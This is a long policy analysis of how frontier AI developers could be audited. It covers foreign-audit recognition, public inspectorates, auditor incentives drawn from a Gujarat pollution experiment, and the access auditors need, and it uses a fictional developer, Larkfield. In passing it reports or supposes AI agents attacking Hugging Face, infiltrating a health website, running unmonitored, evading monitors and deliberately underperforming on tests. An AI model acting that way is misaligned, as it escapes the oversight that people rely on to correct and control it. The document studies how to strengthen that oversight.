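The best argument for recognizing foreign audits is that it uses scarce auditors well. If eight markets each required their own yearly audit of five developers, auditors would complete 40 audits a year. With full recognition, they would complete five and could spend far more time on each. Recognition would also better protect developers' secrets, since every separate audit gives another group of people access to unreleased models.

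Smaller countries would gain the most from recognizing foreign audits. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report to which Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei staff contributed, assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. Most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and at verifying compliance. Such a country could write an audit requirement in a few pages and rely on foreign auditors to do the audits, whereas training its own auditors might take years.

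Two governments could start without a treaty that everyone signs, and others could join when they were ready. Trager and colleagues also suggest beginning with a small group, partly because its existence might persuade the rest to agree.

Some of this may happen without any agreement, if developers apply the strictest market's rules everywhere. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about how likely that is. One side argues that a company can sell the same model in every market and change only the documents, giving European regulators a full risk assessment and everyone else the minimum. The other side replies that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, and that developers will not want to build a separate model for each market.

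The second argument is more convincing for anything done during training, since a model trained to resist misuse in Europe will probably resist it in Kenya too. The first is more convincing for audits, because the report can stay in Brussels when the model is released elsewhere. Kenya might then get a safer model with no way to check that it is safer. A recognition agreement that included access to the report would solve this.

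### What a regulator would need before accepting a foreign audit

A regulator who accepts a foreign audit has to know that it covers what the regulator needs to know. The Illinois auditor checks Larkfield's compliance with the state's act, while the AI Office wants to know whether Larkfield has controlled the systemic risks of its model. Larkfield could pass the Illinois audit without showing that it has controlled those risks. The laws also cover different harms. California's frontier law concerns "catastrophic risk", a category with no direct counterpart in EU law, according to research that Schwab and colleagues cite.

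Auditors may use the same words to mean different things. Martino Lena points out that developers still largely decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose that they made these choices. She proposes a public taxonomy that would show the choices without dictating them. A regulator could then see that one auditor had stopped attacking a model's safeguards after two days and another after six weeks, but would still have to decide whether two days were enough.

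Governments could begin with partial recognition instead of waiting until their laws match. For example, the EU might accept an American verifier's findings on cyberattacks and biological weapons and ask for further work only on manipulation and fundamental rights. A developer would save much of the cost of a second audit.

The foreign regulator would also need to see the evidence. The Illinois act gives even the attorney general only a redacted report, and a European official could hardly expect more. The FRONTIER Act would give full reports to the US government, which might refuse to share them because they describe how to get past a model's safeguards. Foreign officials could read such material in a secure room in the auditor's country. If an American verifier could show EU regulators only a summary, they would be trusting the US government more than the audit.

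A jurisdiction that accepts a foreign audit should keep the right to repeat it, though international practice varies. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which runs recognition schemes for electrical products, has its assessors review one another's work but forbids countries from duplicating tests, so that they cannot use testing to harass foreign companies. The US aviation authority does its own assessments of other states' oversight in addition to the UN aviation agency's audits.

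Frontier AI looks more like aviation, because a single missed flaw could spread to every market at once. Suppose that any competent auditor has a 50 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw. Four auditors working independently would have about a 6 per cent chance of all missing it (0.5⁴), but if four markets relied on one audit, the chance would be 50 per cent. The real difference is smaller, since auditors with the same training and methods tend to miss the same things, but duplication still gives some protection. An agreement could preserve some of this protection by letting each market re-examine a few random audits and any audit that an incident had cast doubt on. The EU could keep this right by leaving Article 92 untouched in any agreement.

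Finally, each side has to be able to stop recognising the other's audits. This is fairly simple when only one auditor is at fault. If the US government revoked a verifier's licence, the EU could stop accepting that verifier's reports the same day and ask the verifier's clients for new ones within a few months. It is much harder when the foreign government is at fault, for instance if officials in Washington told the licensing office to be lenient with American companies. The EU would then have to stop accepting every American audit, and President Trump already accuses it of using its technology laws to target American firms.

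As a milder response, the EU could keep accepting American audits provisionally while its own evaluators re-examine each one, but this would be credible only if it had enough evaluators. The test environments the Commission is building therefore matter for recognition as well as enforcement, because a regulator that cannot test a model itself has little choice but to keep accepting others' audits or close its market.

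## The case for a public inspectorate

A government that employs its own evaluators does not have to take anyone else's audit on trust. Supporters of a public inspectorate would go further and have one public body directly examine every frontier developer. Their main argument is that several auditors, even if honest and careful, can leave a dangerous gap in what they collectively examine when each has a limited task.

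Suppose again that the fictional developer Larkfield lets its agents reach the internet during hacking tests, which its safety framework does not cover. Its Illinois auditor finds no breach. An outside assessor under contract studies whether the finished model deceives people. The EU's AI Office sends written questions about other matters and gets accurate answers. All three have done their jobs properly, but none has looked at the test environment. An inspectorate with a duty to examine the whole company would have to look at it.

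### What public inspectors could do

Intelligence agencies may know which foreign hackers are trying to steal a model, or which step in making a weapon is too hard for terrorists without help. The agencies cannot put this information in a public standard, so a private auditor may spend weeks testing for the wrong danger. Inspectors with security clearances could use the information to design secret tests. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) adds that test results can also be sensitive, because they may show others how to misuse the model. It suggests requiring clearances for the deepest tests of highly capable models. But a government can also clear private experts, so the need for secrecy does not by itself require an inspectorate.

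Inspectors can have legal powers that no contract provides. A private auditor who is refused access can only record the refusal or report it. An inspector with the right powers can arrive unannounced, copy records and question the people there. Such a visit during the five weeks when Larkfield's coding agent ran unmonitored could have ended the lapse, whereas a yearly auditor would find it only afterwards, and only if the company had kept logs. Stein and colleagues found that American officials can get information on demand for random inspections in aviation, medical devices and nuclear cybersecurity, but in accounting only if they suspect something. The FRONTIER Act provides for emergency orders but not for inspectors with these powers.

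Public inspectors would not lose work by displeasing a developer, unlike auditors whom developers choose. Whether a legislature funded the inspectors through taxes or a fixed fee on every developer, no developer could switch to a more lenient inspector. A government would get much of the same benefit by appointing and paying private auditors, so this argument supports taking the choice of auditor away from developers more than it supports using civil servants.

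A public inspectorate would also be the one body that had to answer for failures, so legislators would know whom to summon. Without one, if Larkfield's agents attacked a hospital, the auditor could say that hacking tests were outside its scope, Larkfield could say that it had passed its audit, and a licensing office could say that it had only approved the auditor. The same inspectors would also see every developer's mistakes and could warn one company about a flaw they had found at another. Private auditors may have contracts that forbid such warnings, or reasons to withhold what they know. Stein and colleagues cite the auditors who withheld information in the Enron accounting scandal.

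A single national inspectorate would prevent developers from choosing a lenient auditor within that country, but a developer could still move its riskiest work to a country that inspects less. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues that it is hard to constrain AI with rules made by single countries or regions, and recommends a system centred on the United Nations. Such a system would stop developers from avoiding inspection by moving, but it is much harder to create than a national inspectorate. An American inspectorate alone would cover several of the most important developers.

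### How nine industries divide the work

Stein and colleagues studied who does the auditing in nine industries, mostly under American rules. The cases were aircraft certification, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, the monitoring of financial securities, large online platforms (under EU rules), and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. In each case they recorded who designed the audit, who collected the evidence and who judged it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three tasks. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials only check the auditors.

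Governments tended to be more involved where a few large firms dominated an industry and where audits were "critical", the researchers' term for cases where a failure could badly harm outsiders, the risks are uncertain, compliance is costly to verify and the information is sensitive.

They turn this pattern into three steps for deciding who should audit. A government first asks how critical the audit is. A public body, or an auditor it appoints, should carry out critical audits, and a company should choose its own auditor only if experts understand the risks well and the tests are standard. The government then asks who has, or could efficiently build, the necessary staff, expertise and access, since a small public body cannot handle thousands of routine audits. Finally, it picks the kind of auditor that best fits both answers. For AI, these steps lead to a mixed system.

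| Kind of audit | Main auditor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for critical risks that need access to a model's inner workings | Public body, with outside experts it appoints | Uncertain and possibly severe harm, sensitive information, high cost of verification |
| Standard tests that need only an ordinary user's access | Private auditors under public oversight | Little sensitive information, and competition may produce better tests |
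| Company governance | Private auditors under public oversight | Other industries have mature methods |
| Company security | Mostly private auditors under public oversight | Mature methods, though some of these audits involve sensitive information |

At Larkfield, a private auditor would discover that a manager had approved a release too early, and public inspectors would test the model without its safeguards. This supports having an inspectorate only for the most dangerous questions.

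The case studies are fairly weak evidence even for that, because Stein and colleagues described how governments audit but did not measure how well the audits work. They also scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on factors such as uncertainty and possible harm. Nuclear cybersecurity averaged 2.66, aviation 2.43, the securities business 1.5 and accounting 1.43. AI scored between 1.7 and 2.86, so its need for public auditors could be anywhere from slightly greater than that of the securities business to greater than that of nuclear cybersecurity. The strength of the case therefore depends on how dangerous one thinks frontier models are. The attacks of 2026 are a good reason to rate that danger higher than anyone could have justified in 2024.

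### National institutes under a treaty

People who propose treaties on AI safety often want a similar division between public and private auditors. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and recommends its own terms. Under these terms, national AI safety institutes or other public bodies would have deep access to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, and would test it at intervals during development. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to ensure that development paused. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and governance. The review relies on Stein and colleagues' paper for this division, so it is not independent support for them.

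The institutes' workload would depend on the threshold. The thresholds proposed in the review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ computing operations used in training, and the lowest is a hundred-thousandth of Illinois's. A public body could not test every model above the lowest proposed threshold in depth, and would have to leave most of them to private auditors or ignore them.

The treaty would also require governments to accept one another's results. A government may let only its own cleared staff see the inner workings of a model built on its territory. If Larkfield is American, the American institute would test its model, and the British and Japanese institutes would have to rely on the findings. Countries without the expertise could share a regional institute. The British and American institutes have already tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic together, but a government needs more trust to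 accept a test it took no part in. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution carry out some inspections, to reduce suspicion between states.

Public inspectors would have the same imperfect tests as everyone else. The UK's institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, and rewording a test can significantly change a model's results. Without reliable tests, a right to enter developers' buildings would be of limited use to inspectors.

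### The standards body that Hassabis proposed

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body that would fall between self-regulation and an inspectorate. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he models it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. FINRA makes and enforces rules, monitors the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licenses securities professionals and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). It is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees, but it works under a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

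Hassabis would define frontier models by benchmark scores, so a model that was cheap to train but dangerous would count. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, every frontier model, wherever it came from, would have to pass them before being deployed in the American market. The proposed body would develop its first tests in consultation with the companies and later write its own secret ones. It would work with federal agencies and national laboratories on national security, and could coordinate a slowdown among developers if necessary.

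Such a body would have some of an inspectorate's advantages. A developer could not switch to a more lenient tester, and the national laboratories could contribute secret knowledge about threats. But Hassabis does not propose giving the body a right to enter a developer's offices, and the industry would probably provide most of its money. If five developers funded it equally, each could do great damage by withholding a fifth of the budget, unless the law made payment compulsory.

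Hassabis hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year and described the administration's reaction as "very positive" (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly considering a similar agency that would report to the SEC, while Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Scripps News, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). By 28 September the three reportedly planned to set up their own "Standards Authority for Frontier AI" (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). No reliable source has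 since confirmed that it has opened.

If the companies go ahead alone, their body will have no federal agency above it, and that oversight is the most useful part of the comparison with FINRA. A body that three developers founded and paid for would be closer to the voluntary agreements than to an inspectorate. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Gomez competes with them, but his worry is reasonable, because expensive tests could keep smaller rivals out even if nobody intended it.

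### Objections of timing and of principle

The most practical objection is that governments lack qualified people. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public auditors, with up to a dozen working on a single threat. With a dozen auditors per threat for each developer, testing five developers' models for four threats at once would take 240 people, about six times as many as the EU's AI Office gained when enforcement began. Developers can also outbid most governments for the same experts. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than the companies to know the details, Scripps News reports.

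This objection is more about timing and money than principle. Stein and colleagues count about 1,800 public staff in the American audit system for aviation and 1,200 in the one for medical devices, so governments can build large technical inspectorates when they decide to. They could charge developers enough to pay competitive salaries, and Hassabis wants the industry to provide most of the funding for the same reason.

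An inspectorate would take years to build. Australia announced on 10 November that it would create a regulator for frontier developers, with technical help from its AI Safety Institute. On the same day it released the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a government health website. There is no draft law or starting date yet, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), and the government has not explained whether the regulator would test models itself. In the United States, Senator Maria Cantwell published a framework in October under which government and independent experts would test models continuously and independent auditors would check safeguards before release (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). Her framework is not yet law either, though she could chair the Senate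 Commerce Committee again now that Democrats have won the Senate.

An inspectorate could still be worth creating despite the delay in setting it up. The delay is a reason to use private auditors in the meantime and to start with a small public team for the most sensitive tests. But someone who agrees with Hassabis that AI with all of the brain's cognitive capabilities is probably "only a few short years away" may reasonably prefer a weaker check next year to a better one in 2032.

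Political control is an objection of principle to a public inspectorate, because neither time nor money would remove it. Rubio-Licht notes that the Trump administration does not believe AI presents the kind of risks the industry warns about, and such a government might tell its inspectors to find little. A vindictive government could send inspectors to a company that had criticised it. Companies might also capture the inspectorate. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips behind most AI systems, has become an informal adviser to Trump, according to CNA.

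Whoever controlled a single inspectorate would control nearly all the oversight. With divided enforcement, California's attorney general can sue a company that the federal government would prefer to leave alone. Supporters of an inspectorate can fairly reply that licensed verifiers would also depend on the federal government, which could revoke their licences. Congress could require the inspectorate to publish its findings, protect its head from dismissal and let the states keep their power to sue. Letting the states sue would probably help most, but developers would again have to answer to several authorities.

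Distrust of foreign inspectors is also an objection in principle, but only to an international inspectorate. A state that regards its best models as military assets has lasting reasons to keep foreigners away from them. In November, Canada and five other countries signed a declaration with ten AI companies, which agreed to allow some independent testing. The United States and China did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Still, states have accepted intrusive inspections before. Scholefield and colleagues point out that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets international inspectors visit a country suspected of breaking the rules.

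National inspectorates would avoid most of this distrust and would fit the plan by Trager and colleagues to certify states instead of companies. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants to use his country's G20 presidency to form a coalition of governments willing to regulate AI, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The coalition's members could build inspectorates without waiting for the United States or China, but they would have few frontier developers to inspect.

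## Whether auditors paid by developers report the truth

Until governments build inspectorates, developers will choose most of the people who audit them. A company that picks its auditor, pays it and can replace it next year can reward leniency without asking for it. The auditor can usually be lenient without lying. At Larkfield, the fictional developer, an auditor could decide that five weeks without monitoring were not a "material" deviation, and could plausibly defend that judgement.

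Pressure on auditors to report favorably probably grows with the size of the client. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed most where the company-paid agency seemed to have the most business at stake. That is a bad sign for frontier AI, where auditors have only a handful of possible clients.

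Duflo and colleagues' own research is more direct evidence. They ran a randomised experiment on auditors' incentives and could compare the auditors' reports with the truth.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required yearly audits of its most polluting plants since 1996. Under the ordinary rules, a plant hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

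Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

With the regulator's help, Duflo and colleagues put a random half of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an honest audit and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits, called backchecks, usually within a couple of weeks, and repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the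 next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. About 56 per cent of those readings met the legal limit, but the auditors had reported that nearly 85 per cent did. The auditors had also invented cautious numbers, just below the limit. They reported that 73 per cent of plants had boiler-smoke particle readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but the back-checks found only 19 per cent in that range.

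Under the new rules, the gap between reported and true compliance fell from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when it worked under the new rules. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore cannot explain the improvement. Some false reporting continued, with auditors placing 39 per cent of smoke readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in back-checks.

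About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. This fits the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten.

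The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the change in reporting. A few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces the estimated fall to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the high readings were genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

### Why nobody can rank the four changes

Every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once, because the sample was too small to test each one separately. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the effect came from the random draw.

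There is tentative evidence about two parts of the new rules, accuracy pay and back-checks. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants under the old rules. But accuracy pay started at all of those plants at the same time, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how their reports would otherwise have changed. The evidence on back-checks is even more tentative. Auditors with a recently back-checked client reported more accurately at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those too.

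Duflo and colleagues also give good reasons to expect that the four changes depend on one another. An auditor who earned more but faced no checks could keep the extra money and still take a bribe. Back-checks alone would leave plants free to hire auditors known for leniency. If auditors had been assigned at random but paid the old price, the fee would not have covered the measurements. A legislature that copied only the cheapest of the four changes could not cite the Gujarat results as support.

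Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. A back-check would expose a lenient auditor less reliably in AI, because competent evaluators can honestly disagree about whether a safety framework is strict enough, whereas two technicians with the same instrument should get similar readings from the same chimney.

### Audits of online platforms in the EU

Audits of large online platforms are a closer comparison in this respect, because the auditors also have to judge a company's policies and systems. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, must not audit it for more than ten years in a row, and must not accept a fee that depends on the result.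 The platform still chooses the auditor. If the report is not fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the recommendations, or why it won't.

The first audit reports appeared in late 2024. Large accounting firms wrote many of them, and several contained negative conclusions about the platforms that had paid for the audits. Auditors will therefore criticise a paying client at least sometimes.

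It is much harder to tell how often auditors under Article 37 were too lenient, because the article has no equivalent of the back-check. Under Gujarat's old rules, auditors reported that about 15 per cent of readings broke the limit, when the true figure was about 44 per cent. An official who saw only those reports might have thought the auditors fairly frank, because they did report violations.

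### Who pays the people who assess AI

Most groups that evaluate frontier models are non-profits, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem "as always, is money", and that evaluators need a viable business model.

METR responds to this problem by refusing payment from the developers it assesses. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report on the Hugging Face attack, notes that it took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its standard policy. METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models, however, and estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of credits. The credits were used for experiments, not salaries, but a developer that provides them helps decide how much testing its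 assessor can do.

In a footnote to the same report, METR explains that it depends on "strong working relationships with companies" and did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These considerations affected some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, although METR stands by its main claims and conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this. Most of the conflict of interest remains even without a fee, because OpenAI could still decline to invite METR back.

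Anthropic has taken a different approach with its first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will lead the work. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies already run a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. The signatories may gain work if the big consultancies lose it, but they are right about the incentive. A severe report could put Accenture's much larger partnership with Anthropic at risk, even if Accenture lost nothing on the audit itself.

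Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for funding, access or reporting, and Tom's Guide reports that the company is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. Developers would then not be paying their assessors, but the assessors could run short of funds. One evaluator told Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that his team would have to buy details of unpublished software flaws to test responsibly whether a model can exploit them. Details of a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. A non-profit that could not afford them would have to leave out the test, much as Gujarat's underpaid auditors left out measurements.

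Auditors can also become lenient by befriending the people they audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors get a badge and a desk, go out for drinks with the staff on Fridays, and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The Gujarat results are somewhat reassuring, since the same audit firms became much more truthful when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, so the results provide little evidence about someone who has worked beside a developer's staff for four months.

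### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on employees speaking openly. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, its partner in the investigation.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual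 property. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and couldn't get the IT department to remove that access.

OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that all three had broken its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It called the matter a "significant breach of trust". The three had written a letter urging the company to keep working with outside researchers, and in an internal memo that OpenAI released, a research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. METR declined to comment.

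No public evidence settles who is right, and both sides may be partly right. An employee whose job is to explain an incident to outsiders could unintentionally break a confidentiality rule, especially a vague one. OpenAI has not published the evidence that would show whether this happened.

Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That has not happened so far, and METR was among the four assessors with which OpenAI signed agreements in November. The effect on the remaining staff may last longer. According to CNBC, Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz expects the dismissals to chill speech whatever the truth about them. He is probably right, because employees who do not know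 exactly what Korbak did wrong cannot know how to avoid doing the same. A developer could reduce the fear by agreeing in writing, before an assessment starts, what staff may tell the assessor, and by promising not to punish anyone who keeps to those terms.

### Who decides what the public reads

In September Anthropic's Amodei promised that evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two anonymous sources who said that both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One source said the companies had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one company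 from working at another at the same time.

Both companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserves the right to comment on and approve their reports. OpenAI said it does not want to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

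Anthropic concedes a lot in its reply, because the right to approve a report gives a company editorial control over it, even if that right applies only to new evaluators. If Faculty counts as a new evaluator, Anthropic would have this control over an assessor that it pays and whose parent company is its business partner. The terms were still under negotiation in October, so the final contract may be better.

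Even one assessor can work under very different terms, as METR's published work shows. For a report on the risk that AI agents deliberately cause harm inside the companies that build them, METR (2026) tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and wrote each company a private report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. OpenAI limited METR to 30 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report contained more than 100. METR paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases. It also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI.

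METR was at least able to tell readers about these limits. It states at the front of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement of what was important, but that is much better than not knowing whether anything is missing.

Some secrecy is necessary, but a trade secret may also be the best evidence of danger. Suppose Larkfield's auditor finds that agents can evade the company's monitoring because of the way Larkfield trains them. Larkfield could honestly call the training method confidential, but if the report left it out, the finding might look like speculation. Chiodo's remark to Krywko that a company which reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety" goes too far, because Amodei's proposal forbids Anthropic to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.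 But if the company alone decides what is confidential, an outsider can hardly tell when it breaks that rule.

An investor writing in Financial Express proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold from the public version of the report. The evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for each redaction and the existence of any serious disagreement would stay on record. This would work for Larkfield's training method, because the reviewer could let the company remove the technical description but require it to keep the sentence saying that agents can evade monitoring.

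### How the AI safeguards compare with the Gujarat package

None of the main arrangements for auditing frontier developers includes the first of the four Gujarat changes.

| Safeguard | Gujarat package | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, July text | Company agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Random draw | Developer chooses | Developer chooses; very large developers must also choose a licensed IVO | Developer chooses |
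| Payment | Flat fee from a common fund | Developer pays; fee may not depend on results | Developer pays; the ban on fees that depend on results covers compliance auditors but not IVOs | Varies: METR took no fee for its Hugging Face investigation; Anthropic pays Accenture |
| Repeat checks of the auditor's work | Random 20 per cent of readings, unannounced | None required | Under Secretary may order another IVO assessment | None required |
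| Reward for accuracy | Higher pay for accurate auditors from the second year | None | No bonus, but an IVO may lose its licence if it misses a serious weakness | Reputation only |

Illinois bans fees that depend on an audit's results, which removes the most direct form of pressure, but the auditor still wants to be hired again the next year. Plants in Gujarat could also reward lenient auditors by rehiring them, and the three-year limit did not stop false reports.

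The FRONTIER Act comes closest to the package because an IVO that hides a flaw risks its licence. Auditors in Gujarat faced a similar threat under the old rules, but it achieved little until someone began checking their readings. The Under Secretary could probably add such checks without a change to the bill by ordering second assessments at random as well as after suspicious events. But developers would still choose their own IVOs.

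### Random assignment with few qualified auditors

Gujarat had plenty of auditors. Forty-two firms worked in the study area in the first year and 34 in the second, and they offered to audit more plants than the new scheme included. Frontier AI has far fewer auditors. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, which few organisations could manage.

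Auditors can be assigned by random draw even when few are qualified. Suppose six organisations are qualified to audit five developers. Larkfield, one of the developers, would have only a one in six chance of getting any particular auditor, so it would gain little by cultivating one of them. The draw becomes harder once unsuitable auditors are excluded. If two of the six sell Larkfield other services and a third knows nothing about its most dangerous model, three remain. If each auditor may also work for only one developer at a time, the last developer in the draw has only two auditors left, and both may have conflicts of interest.

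Specialisation also makes it harder to assign auditors at random. Apollo studies deception and Goodfire interprets a model's internal computations, so swapping their assignments could produce two poor assessments. Non-profits may refuse work that does not fit their research. Gujarat's auditors volunteered because the new scheme paid well, but pay may matter less to a group like METR.

A better design for AI would have a public office appoint the auditor and pay it from a levy on all developers. The office could match expertise to the task and draw lots only among equally suitable candidates, to protect against favouritism by its officials. Larkfield could object to an appointment on stated grounds, such as the auditor's ties to a rival, but could not veto it. This design gives up most of the randomness, but the auditor's next job would not depend on Larkfield, which probably matters more.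 It would not create more experts, though it would stop five developers from bidding against one another for the same few.

Back-checks need fewer people, but an office using Gujarat's 20 per cent rate would do better to check a fifth of the work in every audit than to repeat whole audits at random. If it repeated each of five yearly audits with a probability of 20 per cent, there would be about a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵) that it repeated none in a given year. If Larkfield's auditor had run 40 tests, a second team could pick eight after the auditor had submitted its report and rerun them on the same version of the model. For matters of judgement, such as whether the framework is strict enough, the second team could write its own opinion before reading the auditor's.

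## Whether auditors can see enough

Even if a public office appoints, pays and checks an auditor, the auditor can still give a company a clean report in good faith when they have no access to the evidence of a violation. A second auditor with the same access would probably miss the violation too, so back-checks like those in Gujarat would not solve the problem.

Larkfield, the fictional developer, claims to monitor every AI agent with access to its code. How far an auditor can confirm this depends on what Larkfield lets the auditor examine.

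### What each kind of access can establish

An auditor with only the public product has black-box access, which means sending prompts and reading the answers. If the auditor obtains dangerous help this way, other users probably can too, but a more skilled attacker might succeed even where the auditor fails. Testing the public product also provides no evidence about Larkfield's internal agents, which customers never see.

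White-box access includes the model's weights and the computations it performs as it produces an answer. Auditors call anything between this and black-box access grey-box access. White-box access helps an auditor investigate whether a model is deliberately doing badly on a test, or how an agent might evade a monitor, but it can't show whether anyone at Larkfield had switched the monitor on.

Training records show which behaviour the company rewarded. Together with accounts of how the company used its computing power, they can also reveal a model that it never mentioned. Training records show little about what staff did with a model after training it.

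Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. For example, the team that built Larkfield's coding agent had not thought of it as a deployment, so it would not appear on any official list of agents. An auditor who asked the engineers which agents they used might hear about it within an hour. But engineers can forget things or keep quiet, so the auditor still needs records to check their answers against.

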